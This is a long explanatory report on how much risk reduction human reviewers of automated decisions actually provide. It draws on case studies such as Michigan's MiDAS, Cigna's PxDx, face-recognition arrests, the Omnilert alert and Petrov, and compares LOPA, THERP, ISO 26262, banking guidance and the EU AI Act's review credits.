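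If such a fault occurs on one day in a hundred and each error costs about the same, the worst 1% of days are the days with a fault, so CVaR at the 99% level depends entirely on what reviewers do on those days. In the second row, review lowers CVaR by 15%, but a risk model that used the ordinary catch rate would give a reduction of 60%.

A lender can also undervalue its reviewers. One that tested its underwriters before 2020 might have found no clear benefit and assigned their review no value. If Khoei's result is right, they became valuable once the software's assumptions failed. Tests in calm periods reveal little about this value because they don't show whether reviewers have knowledge that the software lacks, or whether enough reviewers are available to use it.

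## Case reports of severe errors and human review

Lawsuits, official inquiries and press investigations can describe a single failure in far more detail than a statistical study, sometimes down to what the reviewer saw and how long she had. Review prevents a loss only if someone examines the case, notices the error and gets the correction to whoever acts on it. The share of errors it stops is therefore

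share examined × catch rate among those × share of corrections that take effect.

If all three are 90%, review stops 73% of errors. If any one is zero, review stops none, however high the other two are. Review failed in four of the five cases below, and those four differ in which of the three went wrong.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed benefits fraudulently and to set their penalties. The software made the finding by itself in most cases, and in the rest it opened the case and passed it to an investigator. After a public outcry, the agency reviewed every fraud finding from the period that people had not appealed. The table uses figures from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination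 cases* (2017).

| | Software alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings re-examined | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

(The often-quoted error rate of 93% for the software comes from an earlier stage, when the agency had re-examined 22,427 cases, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.)

The comparison is compatible with investigators having caught almost any share of the wrong accusations, because the table leaves out any accusations they dropped and the software may have referred cases that differed from the others. Suppose the referred cases started out wrong as often as the others, 85 times in 100, and investigators never cleared a real fraudster. To get the error rate down to 44%, they must have cleared about 73 of the 85 wrong accusations, or 86%. If instead the referred cases were wrong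 only 44% of the time to begin with, investigators might have caught none.

Investigators missed about 9,900 wrong findings, and an interim report explains many of them. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72% of the reversed findings had relied on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone is out of work for seven weeks, then finds a job and earns $3,900 in the remaining six weeks of the quarter. Averaging spreads this over 13 weeks at $300 each, so she appears to have been working while she claimed benefits. An investigator who accepts the averaging will reach the same wrong answer as the software, however carefully she reads the file. The federal Department of Labor later disallowed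 the practice.

Another 15% of the reversals came from reaching the claimant and learning something new. An investigator could have done that before accusing anyone, but staff also had a backlog. Government Technology quotes a September 2014 report in which older cases made up 33% of the agency's workload.

A reversal doesn't always mean the person did nothing wrong. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often failed to supply one. It also said that most of the people it cleared in the full review had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. The fraud penalty was still a mistake in those cases, and it was expensive for people who had just lost their jobs.

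Appeals did little to limit the damage. They resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and the agency later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. The agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan (2024) reports a further $20 million settlement, for which the affected people waited nearly nine years.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

No one reviewed most of Michigan's findings. The American health insurer Cigna had doctors sign its denials, but *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that they did so without opening patients' files. Cigna's PxDx system picks out claims where the treatment doesn't match the diagnosis under the company's rules. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told reporters from the news organisation ProPublica, which published the article.

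Company documents showed that doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total, according to the summary in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. That average leaves little room for careful reviews, since spending two minutes on just one claim in every hundred would account for all of it. Spending a minute on every claim would have taken 5,000 hours, the work of about 15 full-time doctors over the two months.

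The speed at which Cigna's doctors signed denials limits the errors they could have caught. If the reason to pay a claim appears only in the patient's file, a doctor who doesn't open the file can't find it, so a risk model should treat her review as preventing none of these errors. The speed doesn't prove that any particular denial was wrong, because instant signatures would do no harm if Cigna's matching rules were perfect.

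Cigna disputes ProPublica's account. In a motion to dismiss one of the lawsuits that followed, it called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the plaintiffs misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but what the doctors contributed is the same whether or not it is one.

The main lawsuit, in California, was still some way from trial in the summer of 2026. In 2025, the judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward, citing Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The judge dismissed the claim under the federal provision for recovering benefits, along with some plaintiffs' other claims. Another plaintiff left the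 case in August 2026, and the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) recording this names two who remain.

Later that month, the parties told the court that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed that the plaintiffs argue for class-action status by October 29, with the last reply due in March 2027. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, where insurers must carry out a "reasonable investigation", according to Medical Economics. The cost to patients remains in dispute, and in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs listed the financial harm from the denials among the subjects they expected to investigate.

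### Line-ups after a face-recognition match

The way police build a line-up can make a crime victim's error depend on the face-recognition software's error. She can therefore be a weaker check on the software than she seems, even though she saw the culprit and doesn't know the software's result.

Face recognition software compares an image of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with a database of photos and returns the people who look most alike. These results are supposed to be only a lead, but in several American cases detectives went straight to a line-up. The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, describes how police put the software's candidate next to five "filler" photos of other people. The software chose the candidate because he resembles the culprit, and the fillers probably resemble the culprit less. A witness looking for the face she remembers may well pick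 him even if he is innocent.

A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens the check. Suppose the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If police found the suspect through a tip unrelated to appearance, an innocent suspect should look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so the witness would pick him at most one time in six. If the software found the suspect, suppose she picks an innocent one 60% of the time.

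| How police found the suspect | She picks him if guilty | She picks him if innocent | Chance he is guilty if she picks him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tip | 70% | 17% | 81% |
| Face recognition | 70% | 60% | 54% |

After a face-recognition search, a witness's choice raises the chance of guilt only from 50% to 54%, yet a detective may take it as independent confirmation. A risk model that multiplied the software's error rate by one in six would understate the number of false identifications by a factor of 3.6. A larger database could make this worse, because it is more likely to contain an innocent person who looks almost exactly like the culprit.

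These errors harm the people the software picked. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking, and she was cleared a month later. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, obtained a warrant to arrest Robert Dillon, who lived hundreds of miles away in Lee County. Right on Crime, a criminal justice reform group, says the software gave a 93% match and a witness then chose Dillon's photo from a line-up.

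Some cases didn't even involve a witness. Garvie (2023) writes that before the wrongful arrest of Nijeer Parks, the detective's only further step was to compare the suspect's photo with Parks's mugshot. This repeated the software's comparison of the two faces, and a close resemblance was to be expected because the software had searched for similar faces.

Unlike Cigna's doctors, these reviewers don't seem to have lacked time. Dillon's witness saw the photos two months later, so police had plenty of time to check where Dillon had been. Such evidence doesn't depend on appearance, so it could have caught the software's mistake. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over a crime in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, according to Right on Crime.

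After Woodruff sued, Detroit's police leadership defended the software and blamed a detective's handling of the line-up, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. In a brief for Woodruff's case, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a face-recognition result is inherently suggestive. If so, better handling can't fully solve the problem, because the person the software selects still looks like the culprit however well the detective runs the line-up. Fillers who resemble the culprit equally well would remove the bias but make it harder for a witness to recognise a guilty suspect.

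### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a student even though reviewers had correctly concluded that he was unarmed. The county's schools use software called Omnilert to search live camera footage for firearms. On the evening of October 20, 2025, it flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School who had been eating Doritos. The state's inspector general for education later found that the position and angle of his hand had triggered the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. The student's lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%.

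Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the alert first and forwarded it, as Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports. What happened next comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025):

- **7:04 p.m.:** The school system received the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06:** Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
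- **7:17:** The school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- **7:23:** The first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police handcuffed and searched the student and found only the empty bag. His grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that he is now in therapy.

The principal did not notice the cancellation until after police had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department. School safety staff are supposed to decide what to do, while principals receive alerts only for their information. The principal had opened a link in a text message, paused the video and zoomed in on the student's hand. The inspector general found that someone viewing the alert this way on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling it.

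The safety officials caught the error within two minutes, so training them to review images better would not have helped. The correction had to reach everyone who could act on the original alert, which gets harder as the list grows. If 15 people each independently have a 1% chance of acting on a cancelled alert, the chance that at least one does is 14%, compared with 5% for five people. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

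Another option would be to tell principals about an alert only after the safety staff have confirmed it, so that there is nothing to cancel. That would delay the warning by a minute or two when the gun is real, but it could still be worthwhile because a false alarm is hard to stop once it reaches the police. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general's report warns that the school system loses control over an alert when law enforcement gets involved.

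In November 2026, the student and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials. They want damages and a ban on the software until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, according to their lawyers in *Omnilert Litigation* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law).

Another lawsuit concerns a missed weapon, a more harmful error than a false alarm. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a 16-year-old at Nashville's Antioch High School, which also used Omnilert. A student injured in the attack alleges that the software did not detect the handgun before the shooting started. No court has yet ruled on the claim. If it is true, a review of flagged images could not have caught the mistake.

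### Five missiles on a satellite screen

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites indicated the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to pass warnings up the chain of command. He reported a false alarm instead, and he was right. Popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

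Petrov had only minutes to decide, but he had information beyond the computer's output. According to Physics Today, he later said he doubted the alarm mainly because a real American attack would have begun with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground-based radar showed nothing unusual. The radar was the most independent evidence, but it was weak at first because it would have detected real missiles only some minutes later.

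His main reason was an educated guess about American strategy, which would also have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles. One correct override is therefore weak evidence of how often an officer in his position would be right.

Pavel Podvig, a researcher on nuclear arms, accepts Petrov's account of that night but doubts that it saved the world. On the website Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), he makes two main arguments:

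- **The Soviet Union did not launch on warning.** Its forces were designed to absorb an attack and then retaliate. The most that an alarm could have triggered was a preliminary command to prepare them, and no missiles would have flown unless nuclear weapons had actually exploded on Soviet territory.
- **Petrov did not make the decision.** The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically. At least three more command centres would have assessed it, ending with the General Staff, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake.

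The strength of the second argument depends on what information the other command centres had. If each had an independent 10% chance of believing a false alarm, all three would believe it one time in a thousand. If they relied on the same satellite data, and on Petrov's word that the alarm was real, they might all have made the same mistake. The first argument doesn't have this weakness, because it relies on a rule against launching before an explosion.

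The credit Petrov's override deserves depends on how likely a missile launch would have been without it. If Podvig is right, a launch was very unlikely, although even a small chance of nuclear war is an enormous expected loss. Podvig also says that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, and that Petrov didn't know at the time either. He still deserves praise for the decision, but a risk model can't count the entire loss from a nuclear war as prevented by human review.

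The Soviet policy of waiting also made it less risky to override the alarm. If Petrov had wrongly dismissed a real attack, the surviving Soviet forces could still have retaliated. A country that planned to launch before the missiles landed would have faced a much harder choice.

### Missing denominators and unrecorded successes

Case reports can't provide a failure rate, because they don't count the cases in which nothing went wrong. The lawsuit describes the one cancelled alert that ended in an armed response, but Baltimore County's schools have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Staff must have dismissed nearly all of them without anyone getting hurt, so the share of cancelled alerts that end in an armed response could be well below one in a thousand.

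The number of wrongful arrests involving face recognition is uncertain. The ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen, at least seven of them involving tainted line-ups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. Other cases may never come to light, for example if a defendant doesn't learn that police used the software. The rate of wrongful arrests depends on how many arrests followed a match. Twelve wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,200 such arrests, but 0.01% of 120,000.

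Successful reviews seldom leave a public record. Nobody sues over a fraud accusation that an investigator dropped, or writes a news story about a witness who correctly chose none of six photos. Even Michigan's audit of every unappealed fraud finding from the period can't show how many accusations investigators stopped. Petrov's override is famous because the possible loss was so large. Podvig says that false alarms "happened all the time", but semi-official Soviet histories mention others only briefly.

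Failures can also go unrecorded, especially when the victim can't see the mistake. For example, a patient whose insurer refuses to pay may assume that a doctor read the file. We therefore can't tell whether the published cases make human review look better or worse than it is.

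## What safety standards and bank rules allow for human review

Chemical plants and nuclear power stations also have too few disasters to calculate a failure rate. Their engineers long ago had to agree on how much risk reduction to assume when a person is the safeguard.

### A tenfold credit for answering an alarm

In *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), which chemical plants and refineries use, engineers multiply how often an accident would start by the chance that each safeguard fails. That chance is the safeguard's *probability of failure on demand*. Suppose a tank starts to overfill once in ten years. An automatic valve fails to stop the flow one time in ten, and an operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten. The tank then overflows

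0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year,

or once in 1,000 years. Without the operator, it would be once in 100 years.

A person is usually credited with a failure probability of 0.1, which is also the maximum credit. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives no credit if the estimate is above 0.1. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) reports that some companies never credit human responses, partly because human error is hard to measure at a plant. Equipment can get much more credit, such as a failure probability of 0.001 for a swinging pipe elbow that can connect to only one line at a time.

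Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose half of the valve's failures come from a broken level sensor, and the alarm depends on the same sensor. In those cases no alarm sounds, so the operator is certain to fail. Across all valve failures, the operator then fails with probability 0.55 instead of 0.1, and the tank overflows about once in 180 years.

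Bridges and colleagues describe a plant where operators must switch storage tanks before one runs low. The low-level alarm on the gauge they normally use gets no credit, because that gauge may be part of the cause. An alarm from a separate sensor could get credit, since it leaves operators more than an hour to act, but the plant would first have to write down the response and have every operator practise it once a year.

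### Would a reviewer qualify?

A classifier reviewer's probability of failure is her miss rate, so a credit of 0.1 assumes she catches 90% of errors. In the mammography experiment with deliberately wrong readings, even the most experienced radiologists caught only 46%. The LOPA conditions help explain why a plant operator might do better.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, and whether a reviewer is independent depends on what failed. Allegheny's hotline workers were independent of the software's faulty queries but would not have been independent of a mistake in the county's records. Like the operator with one gauge, a reviewer who sees only the classifier's inputs and score has no separate source to check them against.

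A plant operator also has an alarm to alert him when something is wrong, but a radiologist gets none when the software tags a cancer as normal. Her work is closer to an operator's routine rounds, where he has to notice the problem himself. Bridges and colleagues multiply the error rate by five for boring tasks that need full attention for more than 45 minutes, conditions that apply to much review work.

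Whether a reviewer has enough time is easier to judge. Bridges and colleagues accept a failure probability of 0.1 without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, can act without coordinating with others and can see whether the action worked. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, a manual for nuclear risk analysts, compare the time available with the time the task requires. This is a better test for reviewers because some tasks, such as a radiologist reading an easy image, may need much less than 15 minutes. Cigna's doctors would still fail it because they spent only 1.2 seconds on each denial.

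The most important condition for tail risk is that the fault must already be known. Operators get no LOPA credit for diagnosing a novel fault, however skilled they are. Neither the hotline's faulty queries nor the pandemic would have qualified, although the workers and underwriters may have helped in both cases. An organisation that applied the rule strictly would credit its reviewers only for errors it had anticipated and trained them to catch.

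### Ninety-eight drills without a failure

Bridges and colleagues, who work for a safety consultancy, support the 0.1 figure with drills at three companies in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. In each drill, a supervisor handed an operator a card announcing a critical alarm, then timed the response. In all 98 drills, which covered 12 kinds of alarm, the operators responded correctly within the time limits of 10 to 30 minutes. They took about 2 to 7 minutes on average.

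If all the responses had the same failure rate, 98 successes would rule out a rate above 3% with 95% confidence. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the observed rate to allow for the stress of a real event, and the doubled rate would still be below 10%. But some alarms had only five drills, and five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The conclusion that the rate is below 10% therefore depends on pooling different alarms.

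The drills also didn't test whether operators would notice an alarm, because the card told them about it. Noticing is most of a reviewer's job. The drills are reasonable evidence that trained people can carry out a known response, but they provide little evidence about whether a radiologist will spot a cancer that the software missed.

A plant without drill data can calculate the failure probability instead. Bridges and colleagues start from the lowest error rate they consider possible, 0.0008, and multiply it by a practice factor and by penalties for poor working conditions. If an operator practises the response n times a year, including real alarms, the practice factor is

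(250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1000)².

With one practice a year it is about 27, which gives a failure probability of 0.022, easily low enough to earn the credit. But missing or inaccurate written procedures multiply that probability by 20 and slight fatigue doubles it, and Bridges and colleagues describe both conditions as normal in the process industry. Together they raise the probability to 0.88 if everything else is at its standard value. The operator would then have to practise about 38 times a year to get it below 0.1. By this method, a plant with ordinary procedures and slightly tired staff shouldn't assume a failure probability of 0.1 just because it has trained them.

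### How nuclear analysts handle dependence

LOPA gives a safeguard no credit if it isn't independent. Nuclear analysts give it partial credit, using a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which dates from 1983. Let N be the chance that someone fails at a task when nothing has gone wrong before it. After an earlier failure, the chance becomes

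- (1 + 19N) / 20 for low dependence,
- (1 + 6N) / 7 for moderate dependence,
- (1 + N) / 2 for high dependence.

With zero dependence it stays at N, and with complete dependence it is 1. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that these are all versions of one formula:

a + (1 − a)N.

Here *a* is the *degree of dependence*. One way to read it is as the share of cases in which whatever caused the first failure makes the second certain. In the example of the tank with the shared sensor, *a* is 50%.

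| Dependence | a | Failure if N = 0.01 | Failure if N = 0.1 | Largest possible risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 0.01 | 0.10 | no limit |
| Low | 5% | 0.06 | 0.15 | 20-fold |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 7-fold |
| High | 50% | 0.51 | 0.55 | 2-fold |
| Complete | 100% | 1 | 1 | none |

The last column shows the reduction a perfect checker (N = 0) would achieve. Better training lowers N but not a. With high dependence, cutting N from 10% to 1% lowers the failure probability only from 0.55 to 0.51, so giving the checker separate information would help more.

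THERP describes one human action following another, so applying it to a person who checks a machine is a stretch. But its arithmetic can still be applied to the experiments described earlier, by comparing how often people miss the machine's errors with how often they err overall. The 44 weaker mammogram readers missed 25% of all cancers without the software's help and 45% of those that the software missed, so *a* was about 26%. For the crowd workers checking the Sonnet model, *a* was about 41% when they worked unaided and 67% when they saw the model's suggestions. All three values of *a* are above THERP's "moderate" level, and the 67% is also above its "high" level.

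Little evidence supports the THERP percentages. Yang and Park write that the handbook documented no technical basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate *a* using student operators who started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they found values from 20% to 100%, all above the moderate level. These values are probably too high, because each estimate rests on 12 to 16 students and every pair in the list had at least one student who failed at both actions. A pair with no joint failures would have given an estimate of zero.

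The low base error rate that Yang and Park assume also raises their estimates. They set N at 0.001, which Whaley and colleagues explain is based on simple actions such as pressing a button. In the pair with the lowest estimate, five students failed at the first action and one of them also failed at the second, which gives a = 20%. If students would have failed at the second action 10% of the time anyway, a would be 11%. A risk model that used 0.001 for a reviewer would make a similar mistake, because that figure would cover the click that records her decision but not the judgement behind it.

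In 2021, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a newer model of how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. Yang and Park say the alternatives to THERP have mostly stayed in research. Watson and Sides found that other high-hazard industries also commonly rely on a second person's check, despite a lack of evidence that such checks work.

### Drivers who can avert a crash

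Carmakers use the standard ISO 26262 to decide how rigorously they must develop a car's electronics. For each hazard, such as a car braking by itself, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and how easily people could avoid the harm. The last rating is *controllability*:

- **C0:** controllable in general.
- **C1:** at least 99% of drivers or other road users could usually avoid the harm.
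- **C2:** between 90% and 99% could.
- **C3:** fewer than 90% could.

These ratings combine to give a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. A fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation gets level D if it is rated C3, level C if rated C2, and level B if rated C1. Moving from level D to level C relaxes the target for random hardware failures tenfold, from 10 to 100 per billion hours. The credit therefore resembles LOPA's, because the target becomes ten times looser if 90% of people can avert the harm.

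This is more defensible than a fixed credit for any human review, for two reasons. Engineers rate each hazard in each situation separately, so a driver's ability to handle a fault in a car park doesn't count towards the rating for a motorway. The driver also feels the car brake or swerve, without relying on the electronics that failed. A loan officer looking at a wrong credit score has no such direct sign of the error.

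The standard's guidance accepts a test with 20 people as a basic indication of controllability. Even if all 20 succeed, the true success rate could be as low as 86%, below the 90% that C2 requires. Showing 90% with 95% confidence would take 29 successes in a row, and showing the 99% that C1 requires would take 299, so engineers often have to rely on expert judgement for C1.

### American guidance stops mentioning overrides

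American bank regulators have never set a figure for human review, but they used to ask banks to check whether it worked. Under their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, banks were to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track the results. According to the FDIC's copy (2024), frequent overrides are a likely sign that the model needs revision, as are overrides that consistently improve its performance. If reviewers keep correcting the same mistake, the bank should fix the model. Reviewers would then add lasting value by using information that the bank can't easily build into it.

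On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It mentions "overlays" and adjustments, which banks may make when a model stops performing as expected, but never uses the word "override". It also recommends "effective challenge" by independent experts, who examine the model rather than the individual cases a reviewer would see.

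The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it might not cover a fraud filter that runs on fixed rules. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

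The same change removed the most detailed American instructions on overrides, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms. The OCC, which supervises national banks, had issued them in 1997. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) distinguishes overrides based on bank policy, on information the model lacks and on "gut feeling", and asks banks to measure how each kind performs. It also defines two override rates:

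- the *high-side* rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank declines;
- the *low-side* rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off whom the bank approves.

Suppose 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off and staff decline 50 of them, while 400 score below it and staff approve 40. The high-side override rate is 5% and the low-side rate is 10%. Even careful tracking of how these overrides turned out would cover only the 40 approvals, because the lender can't observe whether the 50 declined applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

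Under the 1997 guidance, banks were to phase out overrides they couldn't show to be effective, which put the burden of proof on the reviewer. Neither SR 26-2 nor the accompanying OCC bulletin repeats this instruction. In April the regulators said they planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Overrides that change a bank's capital

The *IRB approach* (2023), an international standard that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets for national regulators, applies to banks that use their own credit ratings to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must record overrides of a model's ratings, name the staff responsible for approving them, and track the performance of these cases separately. They must also have people review the model's ratings, with a focus on known weaknesses. The committee considers human oversight necessary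 because models use only part of the available information.

The EU's version also requires banks to analyse the results for each person responsible for overrides. A bank could use this analysis to find out whether any of its reviewers are like the high-skill judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, although many reviewers will have too few defaults for the bank to tell.

The results of overrides then affect the bank's capital. In a reply to a bank, the European Banking Authority explains that a bank should generally estimate default rates from ratings after overrides (EBA (2019)). Suppose 10,000 borrowers in a good grade default 1% of the time, and analysts move another 500 into the grade who default 4% of the time. The grade's default rate rises to 1.14%, and the bank has to use this figure for everyone in the grade. If records of past overrides are missing or no longer suitable, the bank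 must correct for this as far as it can and add a safety margin to the estimate.

Of these rules, this is the only one whose risk figure reflects the effect of overrides on actual outcomes. But that figure is the long-run average default rate, which the capital formula converts into the loss for a very bad year using correlations set by regulators. So reviewers who improve ordinary decisions could get the same credit as reviewers who mainly help in a crisis, if their average effect is the same.

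### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

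These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments delayed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that score loan applicants, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 requires that the reviewer have the power to override the system. But it sets no minimum share of errors that she must catch, and it doesn't require anyone to measure that share. A provider could comply by showing that the reviewer has the means to catch errors, even if she rarely catches them.

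Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control if it would be disproportionate. The second check helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes, as they easily could when comparing the same two photographs. Suppose each would wrongly confirm an innocent lookalike 60% of the time. Both would do so 36% of the time if their errors were independent, but 48% of the time if their errors had what THERP defines as high dependence.

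### One reviewer under six sets of rules

The differences are clearest in a specific case. Suppose a reviewer catches 45% of a classifier's severe errors. The engineering rules apply to her only by analogy, because they were written for plant operators and drivers.

| Rule | Credit she would get | Basis for the credit |
|---|---|---|
| LOPA | None | Her failure probability is 0.55, above the limit of 0.1 |
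| THERP | At most 20-fold, 7-fold or 2-fold | The analyst's judgement of dependence |
| ISO 26262 | None | Success in fewer than 90% of cases counts as C3 |
| Basel and EU capital rules | Her effect on average default rates | Tracked outcomes |
| SR 26-2 | No set figure | The bank's own methods |
| Article 14 | No set figure | Her ability to understand and override the system |

LOPA and ISO 26262 give the reviewer too little credit, because catching 45% of severe errors is worth something. Their thresholds at least prevent an organisation from claiming a large credit for a weak check. The insurance formula described earlier has no such threshold and gives more credit just for reviewing more cases.

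The greatest danger is that a company could combine the rules by designing its review process to satisfy Article 14, then entering LOPA's 0.1 in its risk model without meeting LOPA's conditions. This reviewer would let through 55% of the severe errors instead of the assumed 10%, so the company would underestimate the number of uncaught severe errors by a factor of 5.5.

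## Measuring review quality and setting the credit

To claim a credit based on its own reviewers, a company needs to know their catch rate and wrong-override rate. Most companies can more easily count the override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers change. This is hard to interpret. All three reviewers in this table override 1% of cases:

| | Classifier's error rate | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Error rate after review |
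|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good classifier | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Reviewer who overrides at random | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Inattentive reviewer, poor classifier | 10% | 5% | 0.55% | 10.0% |

The same problem arises with VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) cites an external audit which found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure could mean that the system was right 95% of the time and officers caught every error, or that they accepted almost anything it recommended. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision is right, because the officer and the software can make the same mistake.

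The override rate is more useful for spotting changes. If it doubles in a week with the same staff and similar cases, something may have happened to the classifier.

### Skill and readiness to override

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, and propose studying this with *signal detection theory*. The theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look suspicious too, so she needs a cut-off for overriding. Her *sensitivity* is how well she can tell the two groups apart, and her *response bias* is where she sets the cut-off:

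sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(wrong-override rate)

bias = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrong-override rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive bias means she is reluctant to override.

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct outputs has a sensitivity of 2.8, as does one who catches 88% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs. In this model they are equally skilled, and the first could match the second's catch rate without any training by overriding more readily.

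Whether she should do so depends on the costs. The standard rule, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to checking AI output, is to override when the evidence favours an error by a factor of more than

(share of correct outputs / share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a wrong override / cost of a missed error).

If 2% of outputs are wrong and a missed error costs the same as a wrong override, the factor is 49. At that cut-off, our reviewer would catch about 52% of errors and wrongly override 0.3% of correct outputs. If a missed error costs $50,000 and a wrong override $1,200, the factor falls to 1.2, and she should catch 91% of errors and wrongly override 7% of correct outputs. Over 10,000 cases, moving from her present cut-off to 1.2 would reduce the cost of mistakes from $4.1 million to $1.7 million.

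These figures assume that right and wrong outputs vary equally in how suspicious they look. Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that this seems to be false for baggage screening, where bags with a threat vary more than harmless ones. With the ratio that recent baggage studies use, a reviewer who moved from 0.5% to 5% wrong overrides would catch 79% of errors, not the 88% predicted by equal variation. A company that asks its reviewers to override more readily should therefore measure the new catch rate rather than calculate it from the old one.

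Measuring sensitivity and bias separately can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Participants who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those without AI, although accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly. A similar shift in a fraud team would mean more false accusations and fewer missed frauds. Participants with more task knowledge had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to how much evidence they needed to say yes.

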